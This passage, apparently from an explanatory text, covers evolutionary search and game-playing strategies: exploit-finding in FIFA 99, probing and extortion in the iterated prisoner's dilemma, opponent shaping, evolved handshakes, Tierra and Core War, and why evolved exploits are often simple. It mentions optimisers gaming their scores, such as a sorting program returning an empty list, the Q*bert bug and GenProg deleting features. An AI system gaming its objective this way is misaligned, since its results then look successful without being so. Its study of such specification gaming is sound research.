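Jörg Denzinger, Ben Chan and colleagues turned this kind of search into a testing method. In work published in 2004, they used an evolutionary algorithm to look for weaknesses in the football game FIFA 99. Scoring should take some skill, so a short series of actions that reliably produces a goal is a fault developers would want to know about.

Each genome was a sequence of actions for the player to carry out. Most random sequences never lead to a goal, so counting goals alone would have given evolution few differences to select on at first. The fitness function therefore also measured how close the game came to the unwanted result, a goal. A sequence that brought the ball nearer to a goal could leave descendants even if it failed to score, and later changes could turn it into one that scored. The search found easy ways to score.

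The exploits most useful to testers are those a human player could repeat. An exploit that requires an exact starting position and frame-perfect timing may matter little in practice, but one that still works after small delays could spoil the game for everyone who learns it. Replaying each exploit from slightly different positions, or with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous input, would help developers decide which faults to fix first.

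## Strategies that take advantage of an opponent

The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its rivals in 1997 exploited a fault in their software. A player can also exploit an opponent's strategy, even when the rules are clear, the scoring is correct and the software has no bugs. Researchers have studied this most closely in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough to analyze on paper.

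In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting always earns more: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way earn 1 each when they could have had 3. The iterated game lasts many rounds, so each player can react to what the other did earlier.

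Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists, and later hobbyists, to submit programs for two tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

### Rules that probe their opponents

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to evolve good rules from random ones. Each rule chose its move based on the outcomes of the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. The genome had one gene for each history, either C (cooperate) or D (defect), and six more genes that supplied an imaginary history for the start of the match. The 70 genes allow about 10²¹ genomes.

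Axelrod scored the rules by playing them against eight entries from his second tournament. Rules' results against these eight accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in their average scores against the whole field. Each generation had 20 rules, and each rule played 151 rounds against each of the eight. He made 40 runs of 50 generations each.

Most runs produced something very close to tit for tat. In 11 of them, though, the typical rule did substantially better, with a weighted average score of at least 450, compared with 428 for tit for tat. These rules always defected in the first round and sometimes in the second, then chose their next moves based on the opponent's reaction. With most opponents they made amends and settled into cooperation. They exploited one of the eight opponents but cooperated somewhat less with two others. No program submitted to the tournament had managed to exploit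 one opponent while still cooperating with most of the rest.

A simplified prober shows why the opening defection can pay. It defects once, cooperates in round two and watches. If the opponent has not retaliated, it defects for the rest of the match. Otherwise it goes back to cooperating, and gives up only if the opponent keeps defecting. Over 151 rounds it would do as follows:

| Opponent | Tit for tat's score | Prober's score |
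|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 453 | 753 |
| Tit for tat | 453 | 452 |
| Grudger, which never forgives a defection | 453 | 153 |

A rule that probes tit for tat loses only one point, so whether it comes out ahead depends almost entirely on whether it meets more exploitable opponents than grudgers. Axelrod thought his best rules were probably not robust in other environments for much the same reason. He added that they would undermine their own success in a population that could change, because the opponent they exploited would become rarer.

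The prober is also hard to reach from tit for tat by small steps. Suppose a mutation makes tit for tat defect in the first round and changes nothing else. When the mutant meets ordinary tit for tat, the two take turns defecting, and the mutant earns 380 points instead of 453. The opening defection helps only a rule that already has the genes to make use of the opponent's response. Axelrod suggested that this is why most of his populations got stuck at reciprocity. Recombination may have helped some of them escape, since only 5 of 40 runs without it found the better rules. However, the difference between runs with and without recombination barely passes a one-tailed test of significance.

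In ten further runs, Axelrod dropped the eight fixed opponents and had the 20 rules play one another. Cooperation declined at first because few of the random rules responded to it, and defection was the best reply to the rest. After 10 or 20 generations, some rules began to return cooperation. They did well whenever they met each other and lost little to the defectors, so cooperation spread.

### Extortion

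A prober looks for an opponent with a fixed weakness, but Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* how to take advantage of an opponent that adapts. Their extortioner plays a fixed strategy against which the opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more.

The extortioner, X, remembers only the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only X did, p₃ after only the opponent Y did, and p₄ after both defected. Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, but *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary argument.

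Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes over a very long match. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of the rounds. The same share is also p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, because each round's outcome determines how likely X is to cooperate in the next. Subtracting one from the other gives

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

The equation holds whatever Y does. X controls its four coefficients, so X can choose them to make the equation relate the two players' scores. A player's surplus is the amount by which their payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection. To demand three times Y's surplus, X sets the coefficient for each outcome in proportion to X's surplus minus three times Y's in that outcome.

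| X, Y | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | Divided by 26 | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more would keep the last column between 0 and 1, and Press and Dyson's example uses 26. With these values the equation becomes

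(X's average score − 1) = 3 × (Y's average score − 1)

If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting. In the long run, X cooperates in an average of 7 rounds out of 11. Y earns 3 in each of those seven rounds and nothing in the other four, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X earns 3 in each of the seven and 5 in each of the four, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

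Y's best reply to the extortioner, X, is to cooperate fully. If Y always defects, X soon defects too and both earn 1 point per round. If Y cooperates at random half the time, Y earns about 1.52 and X 2.56. A player that makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its score is therefore likely to move towards full cooperation, and X's score rises three times as fast as Y's. Press and Dyson simulated this process with an extortioner whose score rose five times as fast, varying how easily Y could change in each direction. Y always ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 against X's 3.94, although they did not prove that this must always happen.

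The strategy works because Y improves its own score without considering that it might be able to make X change. Press and Dyson say that a player with a "theory of mind" could refuse the bad deal, accept a low score for a while, and hope that X relents. Refusing achieves nothing if X has fixed the strategy and no longer adjusts it. A longer memory doesn't help Y either, because Press and Dyson proved that, against an opponent who remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy gives the same scores as some strategy that remembers one round.

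### Why extortioners do badly in a population

The word "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title is accurate for a single match but misleading for a population, where a strategy that spreads begins to meet its own copies. When two extortioners with a factor of 3 play each other, each player's surplus above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player earns 1.

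Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, made this their central objection. A useful comparison is Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. The same calculation as before gives the average score of each strategy against the other and against itself:

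| Player | Against the extortioner | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Pavlov | 1.45 | 3.00 |

The extortioner beats Pavlov by 2.36 to 1.45 in every long match. But whether the opponent is Pavlov or an extortioner, Pavlov scores higher than an extortioner would. In a large population, Pavlov therefore earns more on average whatever the mixture, and it takes over. Adami and Hintze showed the same effect with a relative of the extortioner that holds any opponent's score at exactly 2. It beat Pavlov by about 2.45 to 2 and still went extinct, in their equations and in simulations of 1,024 players. When they let a population of these players mutate, it evolved a different strategy.

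The first extortioner among unconditional cooperators earns 3.73, while everyone else earns about 3. As extortioners spread, they meet one another more often and their advantage shrinks. With these payoffs, the two types earn the same when four players in nine are extortioners.

Population size matters because a player never plays itself. In a population of one extortioner and one Pavlov player, the extortioner wins. Hilbe and colleagues, who used a simpler version of the payoffs, calculated that Pavlov earns more once the population exceeds one plus the extortion factor, which is four players for a factor of 3. In their simulations of evolution among all strategies that remember one round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players.

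In larger populations, extortion still served as a stepping stone. An extortioner does exactly as well as an unconditional defector in a population of defectors, so extortioners can become common by chance. The strategy Pavlov, which cannot easily spread among defectors, can then replace the extortioners.

Extortion lasts when extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes living in them. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to the hosts' current behaviour, and the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The slower population corresponds to X, the extortioner in Press and Dyson's paper. When both populations evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other.

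People are harder to exploit than a population evolving to raise its score, at least at first. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortionate opponents outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous ones, because people gave up some of their own points to punish them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from longer matches in which the volunteers knew they were playing a computer. That fits Press and Dyson's account, since punishing a program that won't change is pointless.

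### Learners that defect and learners that shape

Press and Dyson built their extortioner with algebra. Whether a learning algorithm finds anything similar depends on how it treats the other player.

Take two players who ignore the past, one cooperating with probability a and the other with probability b. The first player's average score is

1 + 4b − a − ab

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating more often always lowers a player's payoff if the opponent doesn't respond to earlier moves. Two independent reinforcement learners usually start close to this situation, with nearly random policies that hardly respond to earlier moves. Each treats the other as a fixed part of the world, so each learns to defect. Once both always defect, neither gains by cooperating slightly more. Axelrod's evolving populations also moved toward defection at first, but unlike a pair of learners, they contained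 enough variety for a few reciprocating rules to meet each other.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) in 2018. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policies and V₁ is the first player's score, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make to its policy to improve its own score. A LOLA learner can therefore gain by rewarding cooperation, because doing so shifts the opponent's next update towards cooperating. Two LOLA learners tend to arrive at tit for tat.

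LOLA looks only a step or so ahead and assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner whose next step it can calculate. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues removed these limits with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which treats a whole match as one move in a longer game. After each match, the M-FOS agent chooses a new policy while its opponent continues learning, and its score covers the opponent's entire course of learning. Against ordinary learners, M-FOS found the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson had described. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, they cooperated.

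Extortion works well for M-FOS because its opponent is a separate learner that adapts to it. This setting resembles Hilbe and colleagues' example of slowly evolving hosts and quickly evolving microbes much more than a single population whose members all play one another.

### Training against a large library

Axelrod's evolved rules faced eight opponents, whereas Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had a public library of well over a hundred for *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Despite the title, they trained most of their strategies with an evolutionary algorithm and the rest with particle swarm search, which also works on a group of candidates. They evolved lookup tables like Axelrod's, small neural networks and several other kinds of player, usually in populations of 40 for 500 generations.

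They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places by median score, and tit for tat never won. The best strategy was a lookup table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points a round, against 2.857 for the best strategy designed by a person.

Unlike Axelrod's 11 successful populations, the best strategies did not defect first. None of the training runs that optimized for a high score produced extortion. Harper and colleagues suggest that this is because several strategies in the library retaliate harshly. The toy prober above, for example, loses 300 points to each grudger it tests. The trained strategies cooperated until the other player defected, then punished weaker opponents.

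Winning matches was nearly unrelated to scoring well. A player that always defects beat about 162 of its 175 opponents, and one extortionate strategy beat about 151, but neither reached the top 15 by score. The tournament's winner, a lookup table, beat only 48. If the tournament had counted victories, evolution would presumably have found much nastier players. Harper and colleagues expect that training for the largest difference in score would also produce strategies closer to extortion.

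Harper and colleagues' first tournament is weaker evidence of general skill than the number of strategies suggests, because most of the opponents had also been available in training. Their second tournament was a harder test, in which each move had a 5 per cent chance of being reversed by error. The lookup table that had won the first tournament did not make the top 15. A human-designed strategy built to cope with such errors won, followed by two that had evolved with errors present. Training against more than a hundred opponents had not prepared the lookup table for errors, because none of its training matches contained any.

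### Evolved handshakes

Changing the fitness function led to different behaviour in the same library. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) rewarded strategies for their average chance of taking over a population, measured against 150 opponents. Each population started as half copies of the candidate and half copies of one opponent. At each step, a player reproduced with a chance proportional to its total score, and its copy replaced a random player, until only one strategy remained.

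Two of the three strategies evolved this way used a secret handshake. One opens by cooperating twice and defecting once. If its opponent does the same, it cooperates from then on unless the opponent later defects. It defects against nearly every other opponent. Nobody had programmed the handshake or set up the search to look for one.

Two copies earn 3, 3 and 1 points while signalling in the opening rounds and 3 in every later round, so each gives up only 2 points over 200 rounds. The signal lets them cooperate with each other while offering almost nothing to outsiders, which solves the extortioner's problem of doing badly against its own kind. Adami and Hintze had predicted that an extortioner able to recognise its own kind would do well, but only briefly, because rivals could evolve to imitate the signal.

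Handshakes were much better for defending a population than for entering one. In populations of 14, the evolved handshaker resisted a single intruder 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent expected by chance. As a lone intruder, it ranked only 46th of 164 strategies, because it had no copies to recognise and its early defection provoked retaliation from the other strategies. The best intruders were strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained for high scores. One of them took over about 21 per cent of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

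The experiment also confirmed the objections to extortion with a far more varied set of opponents. The most successful extortionate strategy ranked 16th in populations of two and 145th as an intruder in populations of 14.

Handshakes probably depend on moves being played without error, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge. With a 5 per cent chance of error in each move, all six moves in a three-round exchange would go as intended only about 74 per cent of the time. In the remaining matches, two copies of a strategy could fail to recognize each other.

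### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, had no matches or scores, but one program could still take advantage of another. Programs could run, but not overwrite, code in a neighbour's memory. A program found its routines by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the nearest match might be in a neighbour's memory.

The parasites that evolved in Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of self-copying programs, had 45 instructions, compared with 80 in Ray's original program, and had lost the code for copying. To reproduce, a parasite found the copying routine of a nearby host and ran it on its own genome. Shorter genomes took less time to copy, so a parasite could produce almost two offspring in the time a host produced one. Parasites could not reproduce without hosts, however, and ran short of them when they became too common.

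Some hosts went beyond immunity and exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the routine redirected the parasite's processor to copy the host instead. This worked because parasites ran whatever code they found, which had also made them successful.

### Specialists and generalists in Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a contest in a similar world. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior loses when it has no running process left. Warriors usually attack by writing a non-executable instruction, called a bomb, to a cell that the opponent is about to execute. Some warriors scatter bombs blindly, others copy themselves throughout the memory, and others scan for the opponent before attacking.

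Researchers have used genetic programming on Core War since at least the early 2000s, and some of the evolved programs were among the best warriors for very small memories. Most of these methods did not work well with full-size memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) succeeded at full size with a version of MAP-Elites that uses a language model instead of random mutation to rewrite the programs. They used it to test whether a changing set of opponents produces more general warriors than a fixed one.

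The fitness function rewards warriors for surviving and for killing rivals early. It spreads a fixed number of points evenly over the battle and divides each moment's points equally among the warriors still running. In a two-player battle worth 2 points, a warrior that kills its rival halfway through earns 1.5 points and the rival earns 0.5.

The fixed version ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3 per cent of these targets, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. That figure overstates the evolved warriors' general strength, because each target had a search devoted to beating it. Most evolved warriors had learned to defeat one program, and on average a single one beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of the human-written warriors.

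In the changing version, each search had to find a warrior that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors not used in the search. The average share of these that a winner could beat or draw with rose from round to round. It rose even when each new warrior faced only the latest winner, so a single changing opponent was enough to lead the search to more broadly skilled warriors.

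A search that faces only the latest winner can also go in circles, as in rock paper scissors. If rock is the current champion, the search finds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and the warriors change without improving. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors that beat one another in a circle, and found 77 per cent fewer when each search faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only one. With more opponents, a new warrior that beats the latest champion by a trick also has to survive against earlier winners that the trick doesn't work on.

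Winners from separate runs also came to behave somewhat more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. Warriors that launched many processes at once tended to do best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every one of them. This defends against almost any attack, whereas a bomb aimed at a particular rival's layout works only on that rival. The trend towards similar behaviour was weak and showed up only across many runs. It also slows down by design when all the earlier winners stay in the pool, since the second opponent makes up half of the pool and the tenth only a tenth. One of the strongest warriors that Kumar and colleagues present still lost to about 15 per cent of the human-written programs, and beat or drew with the rest.

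## Why the strategies found are often simple

Many evolved exploits can be described in a short sentence. For example, a tower falls over, a sorting program returns an empty list, or a Centipede player shoots from the corner. But "simple" can mean several things, and an explanation that holds for one meaning may not hold for another.

### Three senses of simple

A strategy may be simple in the sense that it has a short description. Mathematicians measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A string of a thousand digits that repeats 01 has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings of a thousand digits have no description much shorter than the string itself.

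A strategy may instead have few working parts, meaning parts whose removal would change what it does. For example, the foraging networks that alternated between eating and refusing had almost no connections. Or a strategy may need few exact settings. A door wedge and a key are each a single piece of material, but the wedge holds a door in almost any position, while the key has to match its lock at every notch.

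Strategies that are short to describe and involve few parts often leave room for error too, as in the Centipede program that held one action for a whole game, but not always. "Turn the dial to π" is a short instruction for a single part, yet it leaves no room for error. A player that presses buttons in an irregular order takes a long list to describe exactly, but if any other irregular order would score about as well, no entry in the list has to be right.

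### Robots that looped towards the light

Exact settings mattered in an experiment with real robots. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight robots, each 12 centimetres wide, in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a tiny neural network that set the speed of each wheel. The robots evolved without a central computer by broadcasting mutated copies of their genes to their neighbours. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more genes it sent out and the fewer it accepted.

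In the textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, the robot turns towards the brighter side, so it weaves towards the lamp. In many of the runs, the evolved robot looped instead. It kept turning in one direction and changed how tightly it turned according to which sensor received more light.

The genome was four whole numbers from −8 to 7, which allows 16⁴ = 65,536 networks. Let s be 1 when the left sensor is brighter and 0 otherwise. The four numbers a, b, c and d then give the wheel speeds:

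- left wheel = a + bs
- right wheel = c + ds

The robot turns towards its slower wheel. Leaving aside limits on motor speed, 45,800 of the networks (70 per cent) turn the same way whichever sensor receives more light, as a looping robot does. Only 6,580 (10 per cent) turn towards the brighter side in both cases. Some networks in each group would fail. A looping robot can circle without getting closer to the lamp, and one that follows Braitenberg's rule will overshoot if it turns too sharply or drives too fast.

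Lehman and colleagues report that spinning takes up an extremely large part of the genome space, while the textbook solution takes up a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between slight left and right turns. In the original paper, Watson and colleagues more cautiously listed the size of the region as one of several possible reasons that looping evolved. Others were that looping might survive mutation better and that it seemed to work better. The robots read their sensors infrequently, so a fast robot using Braitenberg's rule could drive past the lamp before it corrected its course, whereas looping worked at higher speeds. In six runs of each, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often than robots with the best hand-tuned network, though the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. If looping was both more common in the genome space and more effective,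 this experiment can't show which advantage led it to evolve.

### Counting the genomes that work

In a simple model, a strategy that depends on fewer genes is encoded by a larger share of the possible genomes. Suppose a genome has n binary genes and a strategy works whenever k particular genes have the right values. The other n − k genes can take any values, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ genomes encode the strategy. Its share is 1 in 2ᵏ, however long the genome is.

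| Genes that must be right | Share of genomes | Expected hits in 100,000 random genomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 98 |
| 20 | 1 in about a million | 0.1 |
| 30 | 1 in about a billion | 0.0001 |

The same calculation works for numerical weights. Requiring a weight to lie within a particular tenth of its range is as restrictive as fixing 3.3 binary genes, so a strategy that needs nine such weights is about as rare as one that needs 30 fixed binary genes.

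Selection can overcome these odds if it rewards partial success. In the six-bit walking example, each correct gene added a point, and evolution could accumulate 30 correct genes in the same way, a few at a time. The number of genes a strategy needs matters most when the strategy scores nothing until all of them are correct, and at the start of a search, when all the genomes are random.

In *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022) found that a simple function can be computed by many more programs than a complex one. Each program in their system had exactly six instructions, each with 200 possible forms, and computed a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no inputs. There are 64 trillion such programs but only 256 possible functions. If a function needs two working instructions, the other four can vary almost freely, so the same program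 can have up to 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, versions. If it needs five, only one instruction can vary, so there are at most 200 versions.

Hu and colleagues sampled a billion random programs. Almost 109 million computed the function that always returns false, while 17 of the 256 functions never appeared. They then ran searches that accepted any mutation that did not lower the score. Searches for a function with 46 million programs in the sample succeeded more often than searches for one with 772. On the way to the rarer function, the searches passed mainly through simple ones. Simplicity was strongly but imperfectly related to frequency. The function with 772 programs needed four working instructions, as did another function with 3,130.

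### Simplicity bias

A more general theory replaces the number of working instructions with the length of the shortest description. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain it with monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, 21 characters are enough to print 01 five hundred times, and the chance of typing them is 1 in M²¹. A genome is more like the program than the printed string, because a process of growth or computation turns it into a body or a behaviour.

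Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this intuition into a bound. If a randomly chosen input produces the output x with probability P(x), then approximately

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, usually based on how much a compression method can shrink it. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x. For the shapes that RNA molecules of 55 letters fold into, a was 0.32, so every ten extra units of complexity lower the upper bound on a shape's probability about ninefold.

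The argument relies on five conditions:

- The rules that turn inputs into outputs are themselves simple.
- There are far more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The rules are not linear.
- Few outputs are like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression method cannot shrink.

Dingle and colleagues also built a system that does not meet the first condition. They multiplied strings of 32 ones and zeros by a 32 by 32 table of random entries, each +1 or −1, and recorded only whether each of the 32 results was negative. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. The table's 1,024 random entries determined which outputs were common. When the researchers instead generated the whole table from one regular row, the system favoured simple outputs.

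Where the conditions hold, the formula gives only an upper bound on an output's probability, and a simple output can fall far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) links such outputs to unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can account for only a small share of the total probability. Complex outputs may still be more common as a group, because there are so many more of them.

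### Evidence from shapes and molecules

Johnston and colleagues tested whether this preference persists in evolving populations. In their simulation, genomes described square tiles that could bind at their edges and assemble into flat shapes. Every shape made of 16 tiles earned the same top score, so selection did not favour any of the roughly 13 million possibilities over the others. Only 17 of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the populations, more than 200,000 times their share of the possible shapes. A symmetrical shape can use the same kind of tile in several places, so fewer genes have to take particular values.

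The same pattern appears in nature. In a set of 34,287 protein complexes, the most common arrangements of six proteins need few types of contact. Natural RNA molecules of 30 letters take only 17,603 of about three million possible shapes. Most of these are simple, and Johnston and colleagues could predict fairly well how common each one was by folding random sequences. For RNA of 100 letters, *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* cites an estimate that the most common shape has over 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences as the rarest.

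The tile experiment is the best evidence for the mechanism, because its designers made all the shapes equally fit. Nobody can make natural proteins equally fit, and their symmetry may have advantages of its own. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in biomorphs, the branching figures drawn by a Richard Dawkins program, but adds that clear evidence will be harder to get from the development of real bodies.

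### Common forms can win before better ones appear

Counting random genomes leaves out selection, which should favour a better strategy once it appears. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) explains why the better strategy may still lose out. Selection can only act on forms that already exist, and mutation produces some forms much earlier and more often than others.

A simulation started with 1,000 RNA molecules of 12 letters that all folded into the same shape. Two other shapes were fitter. On average, 6.7 per cent of mutations led to one of them and 0.15 per cent to the other, and no single mutation led from either fitter shape to the other. The shape that mutations produced more often was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rarer one was far fitter.

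When advantages are small, a new mutant's chance of taking over is roughly proportional to its advantage. The common shape arises about 45 times as often as the rare one, so the rare shape needs about 45 times the advantage to win half the time. Schaper and Louis identify two other effects that help the common shape. It tends to arise in bursts, which give it several chances in quick succession, and it usually tolerates mutations better once it has spread.

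The delays can be much longer in a larger system. *The Arrival of the Frequent* reports that in simulations of 20-letter RNA, the most common new shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations. More than 42 per cent of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had still not appeared after two billion generations.

Engineers usually apply much stronger selection than this. The common RNA shape had an advantage of only 0.2 per cent, but a robot that wins its tournaments may leave twice as many copies as an average one. If its descendants keep doubling, they fill a population of 100 in about seven generations. Any rarer strategy then has to arise by mutation from the winner's genome and outscore the winner straight away, so the first strategy that works can have a lasting effect on the search.

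### Bloat

Programs evolved by genetic programming tend to get longer, which seems to contradict all this, but most of the extra code has no effect on the result. For example, a program may do a long calculation and then multiply it by zero. Researchers call this growth "bloat", and *Going back to our roots* describes it as continuing almost without limit unless the designer restricts it.

*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) presents a method for removing such code from evolved program trees. The method shrank trees by up to a factor of 20 and usually reduced a population of varied trees to a small number of distinct working programs. Bloat is therefore good evidence against a preference for short genomes, but not against a preference for few working parts.

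Counting genomes even predicts some bloat, because a working core of two instructions has many more long versions, padded with code that does nothing, than short ones. Padding also protects the core, because mutations in the padding do no harm. In Hu and colleagues' system, about 74 per cent of single mutations left the program's function unchanged.

### Circuits that nobody can explain

Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit is a harder case because it relied on components that were not connected to its main circuit, and it has no obvious short description. Working circuits of this kind may still be common. Human designers stick to arrangements they can analyse, but evolution does not, so most working circuits could be ones nobody can explain. If so, Thompson's circuit would fit an explanation based on the number of working genomes, but not one based on short descriptions.

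Although the circuit depended on one chip and one room temperature, the search did not have to find the right settings for either, because both stayed the same throughout.

### Simple stories are easier to tell

Some of the apparent simplicity may come from how researchers notice and report exploits. The catalogues are collections of striking stories, and an exploit in which a robot falls over is easier to remember than one that depends on the timing of forty joints. Researchers might also mistake an intricate exploit for skilful play and not investigate it. A short summary can also leave out a complicated mechanism. The soft robots that vibrated across the floor are easy to describe, but their movement depended on which cells sank into the ground and for how long.

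Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting all the outcomes in their samples, including the dull ones, as did Johnston and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues' short Atari programs are also better evidence than anecdotes because anyone can read them, but the genomes used were too small to hold long programs.

### From molecules to game strategies

Evolved game players are often neural networks, and there is some reason to expect these networks to be biased towards simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that random weights tend to give a network a simple function, because a short procedure turns any list of weights into a working network. For a game player, a simple function is a simple rule for turning observations into actions.

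The rule is only part of a strategy, though, because the game's code determines what the actions achieve. That code may contain thousands of arbitrary details, much like the table of random entries that favoured some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues' derivation starts from a version of the bound that allows for this by measuring how much code is needed to specify the output when the rules are already given. By that measure, the Q\*bert bug might count as simple, since the game's code already produces the blinking cubes and the endless points. But this version gives little help in predicting which strategies will look simple to a person. Even for much tidier systems, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats as unsettled which ones show the bias. Applying the theory to exploits in games is therefore a plausible conjecture.

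The individual cases need different explanations. GenProg's deletion of features and the Centipede program with one active output were probably found because each required only a single edit or a single constant. Sims's falling towers are explained more by the score, which rewarded every extra metre of height from the first generation. The alternating foragers had very simple networks, but they also scored higher than foragers that really learned, so selection could have spread them even if they were rare at first. The Q\*bert bug fits the pattern of simple strategies least well, because only one run found it and it probably needed exact timing.

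A direct test would be to sample many random controllers for a game with a known exploit and compare how many use the exploit with how many earn a similar score by ordinary play. For an exploit as rare as the Q\*bert bug, the sample might have to be impractically large.

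## Which strategies an evolutionary algorithm can reach

A strategy that is rare among random genomes may still be easy to evolve if selection leads the search towards it in small steps. Whether a search will find it depends on four conditions:

- Some genome expresses the strategy. The Atari networks of Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw only the last four processed screen images, so none of them could follow a rule such as "stop after 500 time steps" unless the screen showed the time.
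- Mutation or recombination can produce that genome. GenProg only deletes, copies and reorders code that a program already contains, so it can't make a repair that needs a completely new line.
- Selection rewards the steps that lead there, or at least does not eliminate them.
- The budget of evaluations is large enough.

An evolutionary algorithm can often produce the right genome in principle but is extremely unlikely to do so. If mutation flips each bit of a string independently, any string can turn into any other in a single step. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, had an AI agent invent search algorithms and accepted only designs that could try any candidate at any time. He notes that an occasional random guess is enough to meet this requirement. The practical question is how long the search takes, which depends heavily on the score.

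### One parent and 100 bits

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has a single parent. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes it as starting with a random string of n bits and making a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/n, so one bit flips on average. The copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. The algorithm then repeats from the copying step.

Suppose the score counts the 1s. If s bits are still 0, the chance that a mutation corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is

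s × (1/100) × (99/100)⁹⁹ ≈ s/270

With 50 bits wrong, such a mutation takes about five attempts, but correcting the last wrong bit takes about 270. The usual approximation for the whole search, e × n × ln(n), gives about 1,250 evaluations. This is slightly too high because a mutation sometimes corrects two bits at once.

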